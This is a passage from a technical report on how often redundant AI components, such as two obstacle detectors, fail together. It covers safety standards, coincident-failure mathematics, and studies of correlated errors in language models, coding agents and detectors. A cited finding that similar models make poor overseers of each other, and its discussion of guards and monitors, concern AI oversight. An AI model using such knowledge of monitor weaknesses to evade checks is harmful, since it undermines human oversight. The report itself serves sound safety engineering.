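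Some monitors are much less independent. One example in the report is a simpler network that learns from the main model's output and from labelled data to predict how far to trust the main model. Such a monitor depends on the main model from the start. If its labelled data also contain no tarpaulins, it is unlikely to recognise that A's "clear" is wrong.

When a safety argument relies on redundancy, TR 5469 suggests using verification and validation to argue that the networks have no common-cause failures. Developers should use simulation to demonstrate "the absence of common cause failures between redundant networks". They therefore need evidence about the failures themselves, which separate suppliers and different designs cannot provide. But simulation, like any test, can support only an upper limit on the rate of joint failures, and only for the kinds of obstacle it includes. TR 5469 gives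 no sample size or maximum joint failure rate for this test.

ISO/IEC TS 22440, a series of technical specifications, will build on the report. Unlike a technical report, which only gives information, a technical specification can set requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, describes part 1 as requirements for methods, architectures and other subjects, to be used with existing functional-safety standards, and part 2 as guidance on the same subjects. Part 3 will contain examples. Specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing the series together, according to the British standards body BSI.

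The committee's comment period for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* ended on 11 April 2026, the latest stage recorded. The series matters for independence because part 1 could turn the suggestions in TR 5469 into obligations. A requirement to show how often diverse models fail together would demand much more of developers than a requirement only to use such models, which would be fairly easy to check.

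### Aviation limits the consequences

Two aviation standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing ED-324/ARP6983, a standard for aircraft and air-traffic equipment that contains machine learning. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation based on the seventh draft, gave June 2026 as the publication target. That date has passed, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

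SAE's first ballot on an earlier version of the standard closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more that August. EUROCAE expects to publish worked use cases and other supporting information in June 2027, so the first users of the standard may not have them.

The draft deals with uncertainty mainly by limiting its scope. It covers only models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service and do not change afterwards. For aircraft, it does not apply if the hazard assessment calls for more rigour than level C, the middle of five levels. This excludes the components whose failure would have the worst effects. A similar rule in the depot might allow a trained detector to protect empty trolleys but not people.

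Such a limit reduces the harm from a joint failure but does not show how often one would happen. The presentation describes controls on performance, data quality and the development process, but no test of whether two models fail together. It also treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and unqualified, while accepting that safety depends on performance thresholds and tolerable errors. If some errors are tolerable, a qualified model can still make mistakes, and two qualified models can make the same ones.

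*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, recommends new standards and certification processes specifically for AI, and more research on monitoring models in flight.

### What counts as enough evidence

The documents differ in how close they come to asking about joint failures.

| Document | Organisational or design measures | Evidence about joint failures |
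|---|---|---|
| IEEE 1012 | Separate people, management and budgets | None required for these three forms |
| ISO 26262 | Removal or control of shared causes | A reasoned analysis, without a measured joint rate |
| TR 5469 | Eight kinds of diversity, and supervision | Tests and simulation, without a numerical threshold |
| ED-324/ARP6983 (draft) | Process controls and a limit on criticality | None in the committee's 2025 presentation |
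| Neogi | An architecture that makes some components irrelevant | None for the components left out |
| Adelard | Non-interference with safety functions | A solid argument, with methods left to further research |

None of the published documents in the table requires developers to measure how often two AI components fail together. TR 5469 comes closest, but it is not binding. Adelard also asks about the independence of failures, but focuses mostly on whether an AI component can disturb a safety function. Adelard leaves the use of diverse models and ensembles in nuclear systems to future research.

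Direct evidence takes a long time to collect, which is one reason for accepting other measures. The depot's operator needs to show that B misses at most 1 in 100 of the obstacles that A misses. For 95% confidence under the failure-free rule, B has to detect all of 299 obstacles that A misses. If A misses 1 obstacle in 1,000, the train has to meet about 299,000 obstacles to reach that number. At 100 obstacles a day, this takes more than eight years, which is as long as testing the pair directly would take. If A were a better detector, the trial would take even longer, although the operator could then allow B to miss a larger share of A's misses.

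Another reason is that the numbers may not be available. Adelard notes that engineers may find it very difficult to estimate how often a model will fail on inputs unlike its training data. If the failure rate is that hard to estimate for one detector, it will be at least as hard to estimate for two.

Organisational and design measures are therefore reasonable evidence for a modest claim, such as that B will detect some of the obstacles A misses, but not for a claim that gives a particular number. The operator could buy the detectors from different suppliers, power them separately and train them on different data, and still have no evidence that B detects 99 of every 100 obstacles that A misses.

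## Why AI components fail together, and how often

In the 1980s, software researchers worked out how often two programs fail together when some inputs are harder than others. Their result applies to any pair of components, and the depot's operator can use it to see how two detectors can each stay within their own limits and still exceed the joint limit.

### The product of the two rates, plus a covariance

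In the mid-1980s, many engineers hoped to make software reliable through N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and the system uses the majority output. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explained why such programs tend to fail together.

Let θ(x) be the share of programs that fail on input x, out of all the programs that such teams might write. A high value means a difficult input. If two teams work separately, both of their programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the operational profile, with E for the average, gives

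P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

E[θ] is the average failure rate, so (E[θ])² is the joint failure rate expected under independence. Var(θ) cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. If inputs vary in difficulty, two teams working separately will therefore produce programs that, on average, fail together more often than expected under independence.

A camera and a lidar detector may find different things difficult, so they need separate functions. Let a(x) be the probability that A misses an obstacle in conditions x, and b(x) the same for B. Suppose that, in any given conditions, a miss by A makes a miss by B neither more nor less likely. Both then miss with probability a(x)b(x), and over all conditions

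P(both miss) = E[ab] = E[a] × E[b] + Cov(a, b).

This follows from the definition of covariance, which is positive if conditions that are bad for A also tend to be bad for B. Ghanem adds that the covariance cannot be negative if both miss rates rise with the same underlying difficulty.

Suppose that 1% of the depot's obstacles appear in thick fog. Each detector misses 9.01% of the obstacles in fog and 0.01% of the rest. Each one's average miss rate is

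0.01 × 0.0901 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.001,

so both just meet their limit of 1 in 1,000. The probability that both miss the same obstacle is

0.01 × 0.0901² + 0.99 × 0.0001² ≈ 0.000081,

or 8.1 in 100,000. This is 81 times the product of the two rates and eight times the joint limit. Almost all of the joint misses happen in fog, and the suppliers' overall miss rates give no hint of the problem.

Even 8.1 in 100,000 may be too low, because it assumes that the detectors' misses are independent in fog. Some obstacles in fog are harder to see than others, and if both detectors missed exactly the same ones, the joint miss rate would be 90 in 100,000. Sorting obstacles by weather and multiplying the two miss rates within each group therefore accounts for only part of the dependence.

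### How different methods can do better than independence

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to forced diversity, where the teams must use different methods. Inputs that are hard for one method may be easy for another, so the covariance can be zero or negative.

For example, low sun might dazzle the camera but not the lidar, while glossy black surfaces might reflect too little laser light for the lidar but still be visible to the camera. Suppose each problem affects 1% of obstacles and the miss rates are the same as before. The joint miss rate then depends on how often the two problems coincide.

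| Obstacles that are hard for A and for B | Both detectors miss | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| The same 1% | 81 in 1,000,000 | 81 times as often |
| Unrelated, so they overlap only by chance | 1 in 1,000,000 | As often |
| Never the same | 0.19 in 1,000,000 | About a fifth as often |

The pair meets the joint limit if at most about 12% of the obstacles that are hard for A are also hard for B, so the operator does not need the last row.

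Littlewood and Miller found the best way to divide methods between versions for certain systems that need only one working version, as in the depot. They found no simple rule for systems that need two working versions out of three.

In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood shows that redundant hardware components also fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, provided their failure probability varies with the operating environment. In theory, forced diversity can reverse this effect in hardware too.

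*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions more alike. Suppose the depot's operator sends both suppliers the same pictures of missed obstacles. Both detectors should improve, but the obstacles they still miss are more likely to be the same ones, those not in the pictures.

### The coincident-failure ratio and the common-cause factor

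Written as a formula, the coincident-failure ratio is

R = P(both fail) / [P(A fails) × P(B fails)].

If R is 1, the components fail independently, and if R is below 1, they fail together less often than independent components would. R also equals B's miss rate on the obstacles that A misses, divided by B's miss rate on all obstacles. If both detectors miss exactly 1 in 1,000 obstacles, R must be at most 10 to meet the joint limit.

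Ghanem adapts the ratio to a model that writes programs and another that checks them. The engineer divides the rate at which the checker misses flaws the first model introduced by the rate at which it misses flaws somebody else planted.

Reliability engineers more often use a common-cause factor, β, which is the share of one channel's failures that come from causes that disable both channels. If each channel fails with probability p,

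P(both fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]².

With p = 1/1,000, a β of 5% gives a joint failure rate of about 5 in 100,000, nearly all of it from shared causes. That is five times the depot's joint limit, although many engineers would regard 5% as small. Meeting the limit would require a β of about 0.9% or less. The fog example corresponds to a β of about 8%.

Many AI studies report a third measure, the correlation between two components' errors. When both components fail rarely and at the same rate, this correlation nearly equals β, so it is only 0.08 in the fog example. Even a correlation this small can push the joint failure rate far above its limit.

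R cannot exceed 1 divided by the larger of the two failure rates, because two components cannot fail together more often than either one fails. Two models that each fail 40% of the time can have a ratio of at most 2.5, while two detectors that each miss 1 in 1,000 can have a ratio of up to 1,000. A common-cause factor of 5% gives a ratio of 51 for the detectors but only 1.07 for two models that each fail 30% of the time. Most experiments on AI use tasks that the models often get wrong, so a ratio close to 1 in such an experiment does not show that components that rarely fail would also have a ratio close to 1.

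### Programs written by people

Knight and Leveson tested the idea behind N-version programming in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million tests.

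The 27 programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 7 in 10,000 tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 126 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently at their individual rates. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

Using two universities did not prevent shared faults, since in a preliminary analysis every one of them affected programs from both. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. Others tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero but not 180 degrees. These mistakes came from gaps in the students' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, and Knight and Leveson do not blame the specification for them. The student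 with the most experience of real-time programming made several of the shared mistakes.

Redundancy was still useful in the experiment. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that majority voting among three of the programs was on average ten times as reliable as a single program, but some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs. An average over many possible systems is therefore weak evidence for an operator who has to justify one particular system.

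Airbus used diverse software in the A320, A330 and A340. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted communication between software and systems engineers, which helps catch mistakes in the requirements. The depot's operator faces a similar choice, since two suppliers who never talk cannot warn each other that "obstacle" is ambiguous.

### Programs written by AI agents

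Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, language model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed in the million tests that followed. Two or more programs failed on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

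Those totals understate the dependence. One poor program failed 10,469 tests, and its overlaps with the other programs account for about three-quarters of the 115 joint failures expected by chance. Among the 13 Pascal programs, fewer than three joint failures would be expected if failures were independent, but there were 419. There were also exactly 419 among the Python programs and 419 among the Rust programs, which suggests that one mistake caused nearly all of them.

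Ron and colleagues found a likely cause of the shared failures. The specification required a check of whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many agents instead used the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger. This mistake appeared across languages and suppliers. Of the 210 possible pairs among the 21 programs that failed at least one test, 121 failed on exactly the same tests.

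Majority voting still reduced the average number of failed tests, from 387 for a single program to 131 across all 17,296 possible groups of three. However, one poor program accounts for more than half of the 387, and the other two members of a group can outvote it. Without that program, the average program would have failed about 173 tests. The worst groups still failed 419 tests, so voting removed the isolated mistakes but not the shared one.

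The launch program is a single task, but *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 224 programming-contest problems. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages, with three styles of prompt. The researchers left out problems that were too easy or too hard for most models, and discarded solutions that failed basic tests. Voting among three of the remaining programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.90, and voting among five raised it to 0.91. These gains were only 43% and 44% of what they would have been if the programs had failed independently.

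When all three programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 0.27 of the possible gain, and changing the prompt made almost no difference. But groups from one model were slightly more reliable in absolute terms than mixed groups of three (0.92 against 0.90), probably because the better models supplied more of the one-model groups. Replacing a good model with a worse one for the sake of diversity can therefore make a system less reliable.

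Nogueira and colleagues also found that 72% of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, compared with 66% on ordinary inputs. Part of this difference may arise because each problem had about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones, and more tests make dependence easier to detect. Still, the finding fits Eckhardt and Lee's model, in which joint failures concentrate on difficult inputs.

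### Language models that answer the same questions

The largest study of shared errors, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), examined more than 350 language models on two public leaderboards and a job applicant screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture shared more errors, but so did larger and more accurate models, even when their developers and architectures differed.

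*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that models' errors become more alike as capability rises, using a different measure, which adjusts for the agreement expected by chance. The paper concludes that relying on models to oversee other models is risky.

Kim and colleagues' 60% is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It does not show how often both are wrong, which is the joint failure rate. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others, which may lead good models to choose the same ones. Only the joint failure rate matters for the depot, because a detector can miss an obstacle in just one way, by reporting a clear track.

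Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what shared errors cost a panel. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, the panel is worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

independent votes. On the main data set, φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.18 votes. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6, so even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth fewer than three independent ones.

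The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the questions, hardly better than its best member at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

Kohli then checked whether the hard questions explained the shortfall. Sorting the questions into three groups by how much the 100 people had disagreed accounted for only 6.8% of it, and ten groups accounted for 13.5%. Difficulty for people is evidently a poor guide to difficulty for these models. The depot's operator would have the same problem after sorting obstacles by fog, darkness and size, because the detectors may share a weakness that nobody would think to list. However, the "correct" answers are majority opinions, so on disputed questions the judges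 may have shared a defensible minority view.

Pairing models from different families does little to stop them from accepting the same false statements. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) had 15 models judge whether fixed statements were true, and measured how often two models accepted the same false statement. Much of the study used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

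The formula for joint failure explains this. For two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ and error correlation ρ,

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

When error rates are high, the product p₁p₂ is large, so lowering the correlation changes the joint error rate by only about one percentage point. For the depot's detectors, the product is only 1 in 1,000,000, and correlation accounts for nearly all of the joint miss rate. If a change of supplier lowered the correlation between their errors by the same proportion, the joint miss rate would fall by almost that proportion.

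Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They give each model a statement and its opposite, for example that 61 is below 72 and that it is above 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two models that accept the same pair share an error. The method gives only a minimum for the number of shared errors, because models that are consistently wrong never contradict themselves. For example, a detector that reports every tarpaulin as clear track would pass this check.

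No method of voting, or of choosing the best answer from a group of models, can succeed on a question that every model gets wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, reports that estimates from pairwise correlations underestimate the rate of such questions by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. The rate also depends on the test format. One set of science questions included some that every model got wrong when writing its own answer, but almost none that every model got wrong when choosing from a list. Lucky guesses on a multiple-choice test can make a group of models look more diverse than it is.

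### A second copy, a second model or a second vendor

The studies so far compare whatever models were available. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead changed one component on purpose and measured the effect. In their main experiment, one agent worked on a task and passed it to another, and fixed rules determined whether each had broken a hard constraint. They ran 18,000 such tasks, 6,000 for each type of pair, always using the same small Mistral model for the first agent.

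| Second agent | First fails | Second fails | Both fail | Both, if independent | Both fail, when either does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 90.0% |
| Different model, same vendor | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 73.6% |
| Different model, different vendor | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 79.4% |

The same-model pair has a coincident-failure ratio of 2.48, close to the maximum of 2.54 possible with failure rates this high. The second copy was therefore almost worthless as a check.

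The last column is misleading as a comparison of vendors. The other model from the same vendor was weaker and had many failures of its own, which lowers the share of failures in common and makes a different vendor look worse. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore prefer the odds ratio, which divides the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed by the odds that it fails when the first has not. This ratio does not automatically change when one agent fails more often. It was 784 for the same model, 131 for a different model from the same vendor and 107 for a different vendor. The difference between 131 and 107 is small enough to be chance. They had predicted that a change of vendor would help, and they report that the prediction failed.

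Because the second agent received the first one's work, some joint failures may have spread from the first to the second. But the same pattern appeared in two smaller experiments where the agents worked separately. In one of them, two agents kept the same model while a third switched, and the two agents' failures overlapped as much as before. This is good evidence that the change of model caused the drop in shared failures.

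In another test, a stronger model, Grok 4.5, did the first step and failed on only 1.7% of 1,901 tasks. The reported figures imply that the second agent failed on all of those tasks too. The coincident-failure ratio was about 17, again close to its maximum. The agents did pass work along in this test, so the first agent's failures may have caused the second's. The result still shows how quickly the ratio can rise as failures become rare.

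### Object detectors

Studies of object detectors are more relevant to the depot. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) tested detectors on driving-simulator images in which the objects were known. They counted both missed objects and false detections as errors, and calculated how often at least one detector in a group was right. This rose from 80.6% with one detector to 90.4% with two different models and 95.6% with five, so all five models failed together in 4.4% of cases.

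They also tested all 21 pairs from a set of seven models. The table gives three of these pairs, including the one with the fewest shared errors. YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n belong to the same model family.

| Pair | Both wrong | At least one wrong | Coincident-failure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n | 15.6% | 25.0% | At least 3.8 |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 9.6% | 27.5% | At least 2.8 |
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 32.2% | At least 1.8 |

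The last column is calculated from the other two, which add up to the sum of the two models' error rates. If the models erred independently, their shared error rate would be the product of their individual rates. For a given sum, that product is largest when the rates are equal, so it is at most the square of half the sum. Even the best pair made the same error nearly twice as often as this maximum. As expected, models with similar designs shared more errors.

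FCOS and SSD shared few errors partly because each was often wrong when the other was right. SSD was also the weakest of the five models that Nagao and Machida scored individually. In the depot, where either detector can stop the train, such a pair would miss fewer obstacles but cause more unnecessary stops.

Extra cameras helped less than extra models. With five cameras mounted up to 60 centimetres either side of the centre, a single model was right on at least one of the five images in 90.3% of cases, about the same as two different models with one camera. A small change of viewpoint does little to help a model that has never learned to recognise an object. However, no camera was far enough from the centre to see round a large obstruction, and the tests did not include a different kind of sensor.

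### Predicting which models will fail together

Joint failures take a long time to observe, so it would be useful to predict them from other evidence. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, try to do this by compressing text. If a compression program can shrink two models' answers much further together than separately, the answers share patterns. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended questions and removed the effects of the answers' length and the characters they contained. They then tested whether models whose answers shared fewer patterns were also less likely to give the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks.

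The relationship appeared on all ten but was modest, with an average correlation of −0.216. Differences in what the answers meant added no predictive value beyond the compression measure. Under majority voting, groups of five models chosen for their diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other equally capable groups.

This could help a team choose between candidate models before it has any labelled tests of its own. It is far too weak to support a number in a safety case, and it would not transfer easily to detectors, because a detector that outputs only "obstacle" or "clear" gives a compression program very little information to compress.

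### Where the studies disagree

Studies disagree most sharply about how capability affects shared failures. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found that better models make more similar errors, while Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures than weaker ones. Both findings may be right. Kim and colleagues looked at which wrong answer two models choose on multiple-choice questions, whereas Nogueira and colleagues looked at which tests a program fails. A strong model that avoids simple mistakes may have only a few unusual failures in its code, yet still choose the same wrong option as other models on a hard question. Nogueira and colleagues also used only twelve models, several of them small or old. It would be unwise to assume either trend applies to the next generation of detectors.

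The studies also seem to disagree about whether voting is worthwhile, largely because they make different comparisons. Ron and colleagues find a large gain when they compare a group with the average program, while Kohli finds almost none when comparing a panel with its best member. Voting would have gained nothing in the other experiment by Kohli's standard, since 27 of the 48 programs had no failures to remove. Comparison with the average is fair when nobody can tell beforehand which component is best. An operator who has good test results for each detector should expect a smaller gain from voting.

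Studies of changing suppliers differ more in the size of the effect than in its direction. Using one model twice was the least independent choice in each study that included it. Using a different model reduces the dependence, but the further benefit of changing vendor varies. Kim and colleagues found substantially more correlated errors among models from the same developer, while Bhardwaj and colleagues detected no benefit from changing the vendor as well as the model. A safety case that cites "different vendors" as its main evidence of independence therefore relies on a benefit that may not exist for its components.

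### From text and code to sensors

The reason for joint failure also applies at the depot. Eckhardt and Lee's argument assumes only that some inputs are harder than others, and Littlewood showed that it applies to hardware. Every experiment that compared the rate of joint failures with the rate expected under independence found it was higher, whether the components were students' programs, language models or object detectors. An operator who simply multiplies A's and B's miss rates is therefore assuming independence, which did not hold in any of these experiments.

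The numbers from these language model studies do not carry over to detectors A and B. The language models received identical text, while a camera and a lidar receive different signals from the same obstacle, so they can differ in ways that two language models cannot. The true ratio for A and B may therefore be lower than for two cameras. But fog, dirt and a shared power supply can affect both detectors at once, and a text benchmark contains nothing like them. Language models also learn from overlapping collections of public text, whereas two suppliers of depot detectors may share hardly any training data, or may have bought the same set.

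The choice of test inputs is another obstacle. Knight and Leveson drew their tests at random from everything the program could receive, as did Ron and colleagues. Nogueira and colleagues picked problems of medium difficulty, and the leaderboards contain whatever questions their designers chose. The covariance depends on how often difficult inputs occur in use, so even an exact measurement on a benchmark would be wrong for a depot with more fog or tarpaulins than the benchmark.

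Failure rates differ too. The models in most of these experiments were wrong between 10% and 50% of the time, and their ratios of 2 or 3 were often close to the maximum possible at those rates. The programs in the two launch experiments failed about as rarely as the depot's detectors, but their totals count any overlap among dozens of programs, not the failures of one pair. None of the experiments pairs a camera with a lidar at 1 miss in 1,000. If the ratio for A and B is 3, the pair comfortably meets its joint limit, but at a ratio of 80 its joint miss rate is eight times the limit. The operator cannot determine from the published experiments which ratio is closer to the truth.

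## Ways to justify independence or do without it

The depot's operator cannot determine from published experiments or a trial of reasonable length how often detectors A and B miss the same obstacle. The operator could still argue for the joint limit by pairing a learned detector with a channel simple enough to be perfect, putting a conventional guard around the learned detector, calculating the worst joint failure rate that the available measurements allow, or finding and removing the causes of failure that the detectors share.

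### A channel simple enough to be perfect

The first argument comes from the British nuclear power station Sizewell B, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody thought it plausible to claim that it had no faults, and its target was at most 1 failure per 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and an assessor might reasonably believe that its design has no faults. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2011) shows how to combine the failure rate of one channel with the probability that the other is imperfect.

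Suppose the depot's operator replaces detector B with a scanner that has no learned parts. It applies the brakes whenever a laser pulse returns from the space just above the rails. The argument has four premises:

1. Detector A misses a randomly chosen obstacle with probability p.
2. The scanner is either perfect, meaning that it will never miss an obstacle however long it is in use, or imperfect. The probability that it is imperfect is q.
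3. In the worst case, an imperfect scanner misses every obstacle that A misses.
4. Given p, the scanner's imperfection has no bearing on whether A misses the next obstacle.

Both can miss an obstacle only if A misses it and the scanner is imperfect, so

P(both miss) ≤ p × q.

If p is 1 in 1,000 and q is 1 in 100, the result is 1 in 100,000, exactly the joint limit.

Multiplying by q is legitimate because imperfection is a permanent property of the scanner and does not change with the weather. Multiplying two miss rates would be wrong, because fog may raise both. The third premise already allows for an imperfect scanner that fails at the worst moments. To define q for a single device, Littlewood and Rushby imagine all the versions that the same development process might have produced, and take q to be the share with a fault that could ever matter.

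A learned detector cannot take the scanner's place. Detector B's limit allows some misses, so q would be 1 and the bound would be no better than A's miss rate. Even for the scanner, one miss in final testing would disprove the claim of perfection, and Littlewood and Rushby would then replace the whole channel.

Dependence returns when the assessor is unsure of p and q. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the requirement defines "obstacle" wrongly. If the definition is right, A misses 1 obstacle in 10,000 and q is 1 in 1,000. If it is wrong, A misses 91 in 10,000 and q is 91 in 1,000. The averages are still 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, but the average of the product is about 8.3 in 100,000 rather than 1 in 100,000, because the same mistake raises both numbers.

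Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by moving the shared doubts into a separate term. Let C be the probability of a problem common to both channels, and assume that both fail if there is one. Then

P(both miss) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p × q.

Littlewood and Rushby suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, which is also the recommended limit for claims about common-cause faults in British civil nuclear systems. The total is then about 2 in 100,000, twice the depot's joint limit. A better scanner would not solve the problem, because C alone uses up the whole limit. They think 1 in 10 million could be plausible for genuine common-cause faults, but chose the larger figure to cover linked doubts as well. The operator would need good reasons to use a figure between the two.

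Another option is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts", a result that Littlewood and Rushby credit to Littlewood and Povyakalo. If the assessor is 95% sure that p is below 1 in 1,000 and 95% sure that q is below 1 in 100, they can be at least 90% sure that the joint miss rate is below 1 in 100,000, however closely the two doubts are linked. This gives confidence in a bound, and the operator would still have to decide whether 90% is enough.

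The value of q is open to challenge because engineers have no experience of estimating it. Littlewood and Rushby admit this and describe 1 in 100 as deliberately cautious. They also argue that the methods used for the most critical aircraft software are best understood as producing evidence of perfection, and that the record of that software supports small values of q.

A perfect channel can also check for the wrong condition. In 1997, an Airbus A300 flying as American Airlines Flight 903 stalled repeatedly. A monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as impossible, and therefore as a sign of a faulty data connection. The monitor worked as designed, but the roll rates were real, and the automatic reset that followed blanked the pilots' instrument displays as they tried to recover. Likewise, a scanner that perfectly detects anything more than 10 centimetres above the rails will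 miss every flat tarpaulin. How well a rule matches real obstacles varies from one obstacle to the next, so Littlewood and Rushby treat it as a question of reliability, which q does not cover.

### A guard around the learned component

A guard can check what the learned component proposes to do instead of repeating its work. In the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha devised for control systems, a capable but unverified controller normally runs the system, and a simple verified one takes over when the system approaches an unsafe state. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, apply the idea to self-driving cars and prove that the final action is always safe under three assumptions:

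1. Every action that the guard approves really is safe.
2. The vehicle starts in a state from which the guard has a safe action, such as braking, and that action always leads to another such state.
3. The guard is operating in the conditions for which engineers verified it.

This argument does not use the learned component's failure rate, so nobody has to estimate it. In Bansal and colleagues' version, the guard first reports which constraint the learned component has broken and lets it suggest another action. This avoids some unnecessary stops without reducing safety, because the guard checks the second suggestion too.

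The first assumption is the difficult one, because a guard needs information about the vehicle's surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, point out that a self-driving car gets this information from learned perception. A guard that relies on the same perception inherits its mistakes. If detector A misses the tarpaulin, a guard that relies on A will let the car drive on, even if the guard's own software has no faults.

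Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore give the guard its own simple sensor. Their example is automatic emergency braking, which uses a sensor such as radar and a conventional control law. Engineers can provide strong assurance for it within narrow conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. But it may brake unnecessarily or too hard, which could cause a rear-end collision.

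To reduce these interventions, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a third system between the main one and the emergency brake. The main system might identify an object as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. The middle system, which has a simpler learned model, might detect only a possible hazard and change lanes early. It does not need to be strongly independent of the main system, because safety still depends on the emergency brake and the middle system only has to reduce how often the brake acts.

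An earlier design, Perception Simplex, has a guard of this kind. It uses a conventional lidar algorithm that is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x whenever

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Suppose that k is 0.01 and b is 0.1 metres. At 20 metres, the guard will detect anything at least 30 centimetres high, and the train must go slowly enough to stop within that distance. A tarpaulin less than 10 centimetres high is outside the guarantee at any distance. Bansal and colleagues also assume that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary, so the guarantee does not cover a person who steps onto the track.

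A guard without a guarantee has to rely on measured coverage, which is the share of the main component's failures that it catches. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, argue that engineers accept such checkers too readily, because coverage is as hard to assess as the joint failure rate of two similar channels. Let θ(x) be the probability that the main component fails on input x, and c(x) the guard's coverage on that input. Then

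P(uncaught failure) = E[θ] × (1 − E[c]) − Cov(θ, c).

If coverage is lowest on the inputs where the main component fails most, the covariance is negative and more failures get through than expected from the averages.

Coverage also changes with the component being guarded. Suppose detector A misses 10 obstacles in 10,000 and a guard catches 9 of them. After retraining, A misses 4, but the guard catches only 1 of them. The detector has improved, yet three obstacles now get through instead of one. Measuring coverage with deliberately inserted faults does not avoid the problem, because Popov and Strigini find no general reason why a guard should catch real design faults as often as inserted ones. They make an exception for hardware faults caused by radiation, where engineers can speed up the tests with stronger radiation while keeping the same mix of faults.

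A proven detection range answers this objection well. If the guard detects every obstacle of a certain size, it catches every such obstacle that A misses, whichever version of A is on the train. The operator then has to measure only how often obstacles fall outside the range.

### What Synergistic Simplex means by independence

A guard that brakes for every object it detects will stop a car too often. Synergistic Simplex therefore lets the guard use one output of the learned system, the position of the lane markings. The guard brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in the next lane and ignores anything farther away. According to Bansal and colleagues, certification standards prohibit a safety layer from using such unverifiable information. They argue that using the lane position is acceptable if lane detection is independent of obstacle detection.

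They define independence with a graph in which arrows lead from each function to the functions that depend on it. Two functions are independent if no path leads from either one to the other. This condition is structural and does not limit how often the functions fail together. It rules out faults spreading from one function to the other, but two functions fed by the same source still count as independent.

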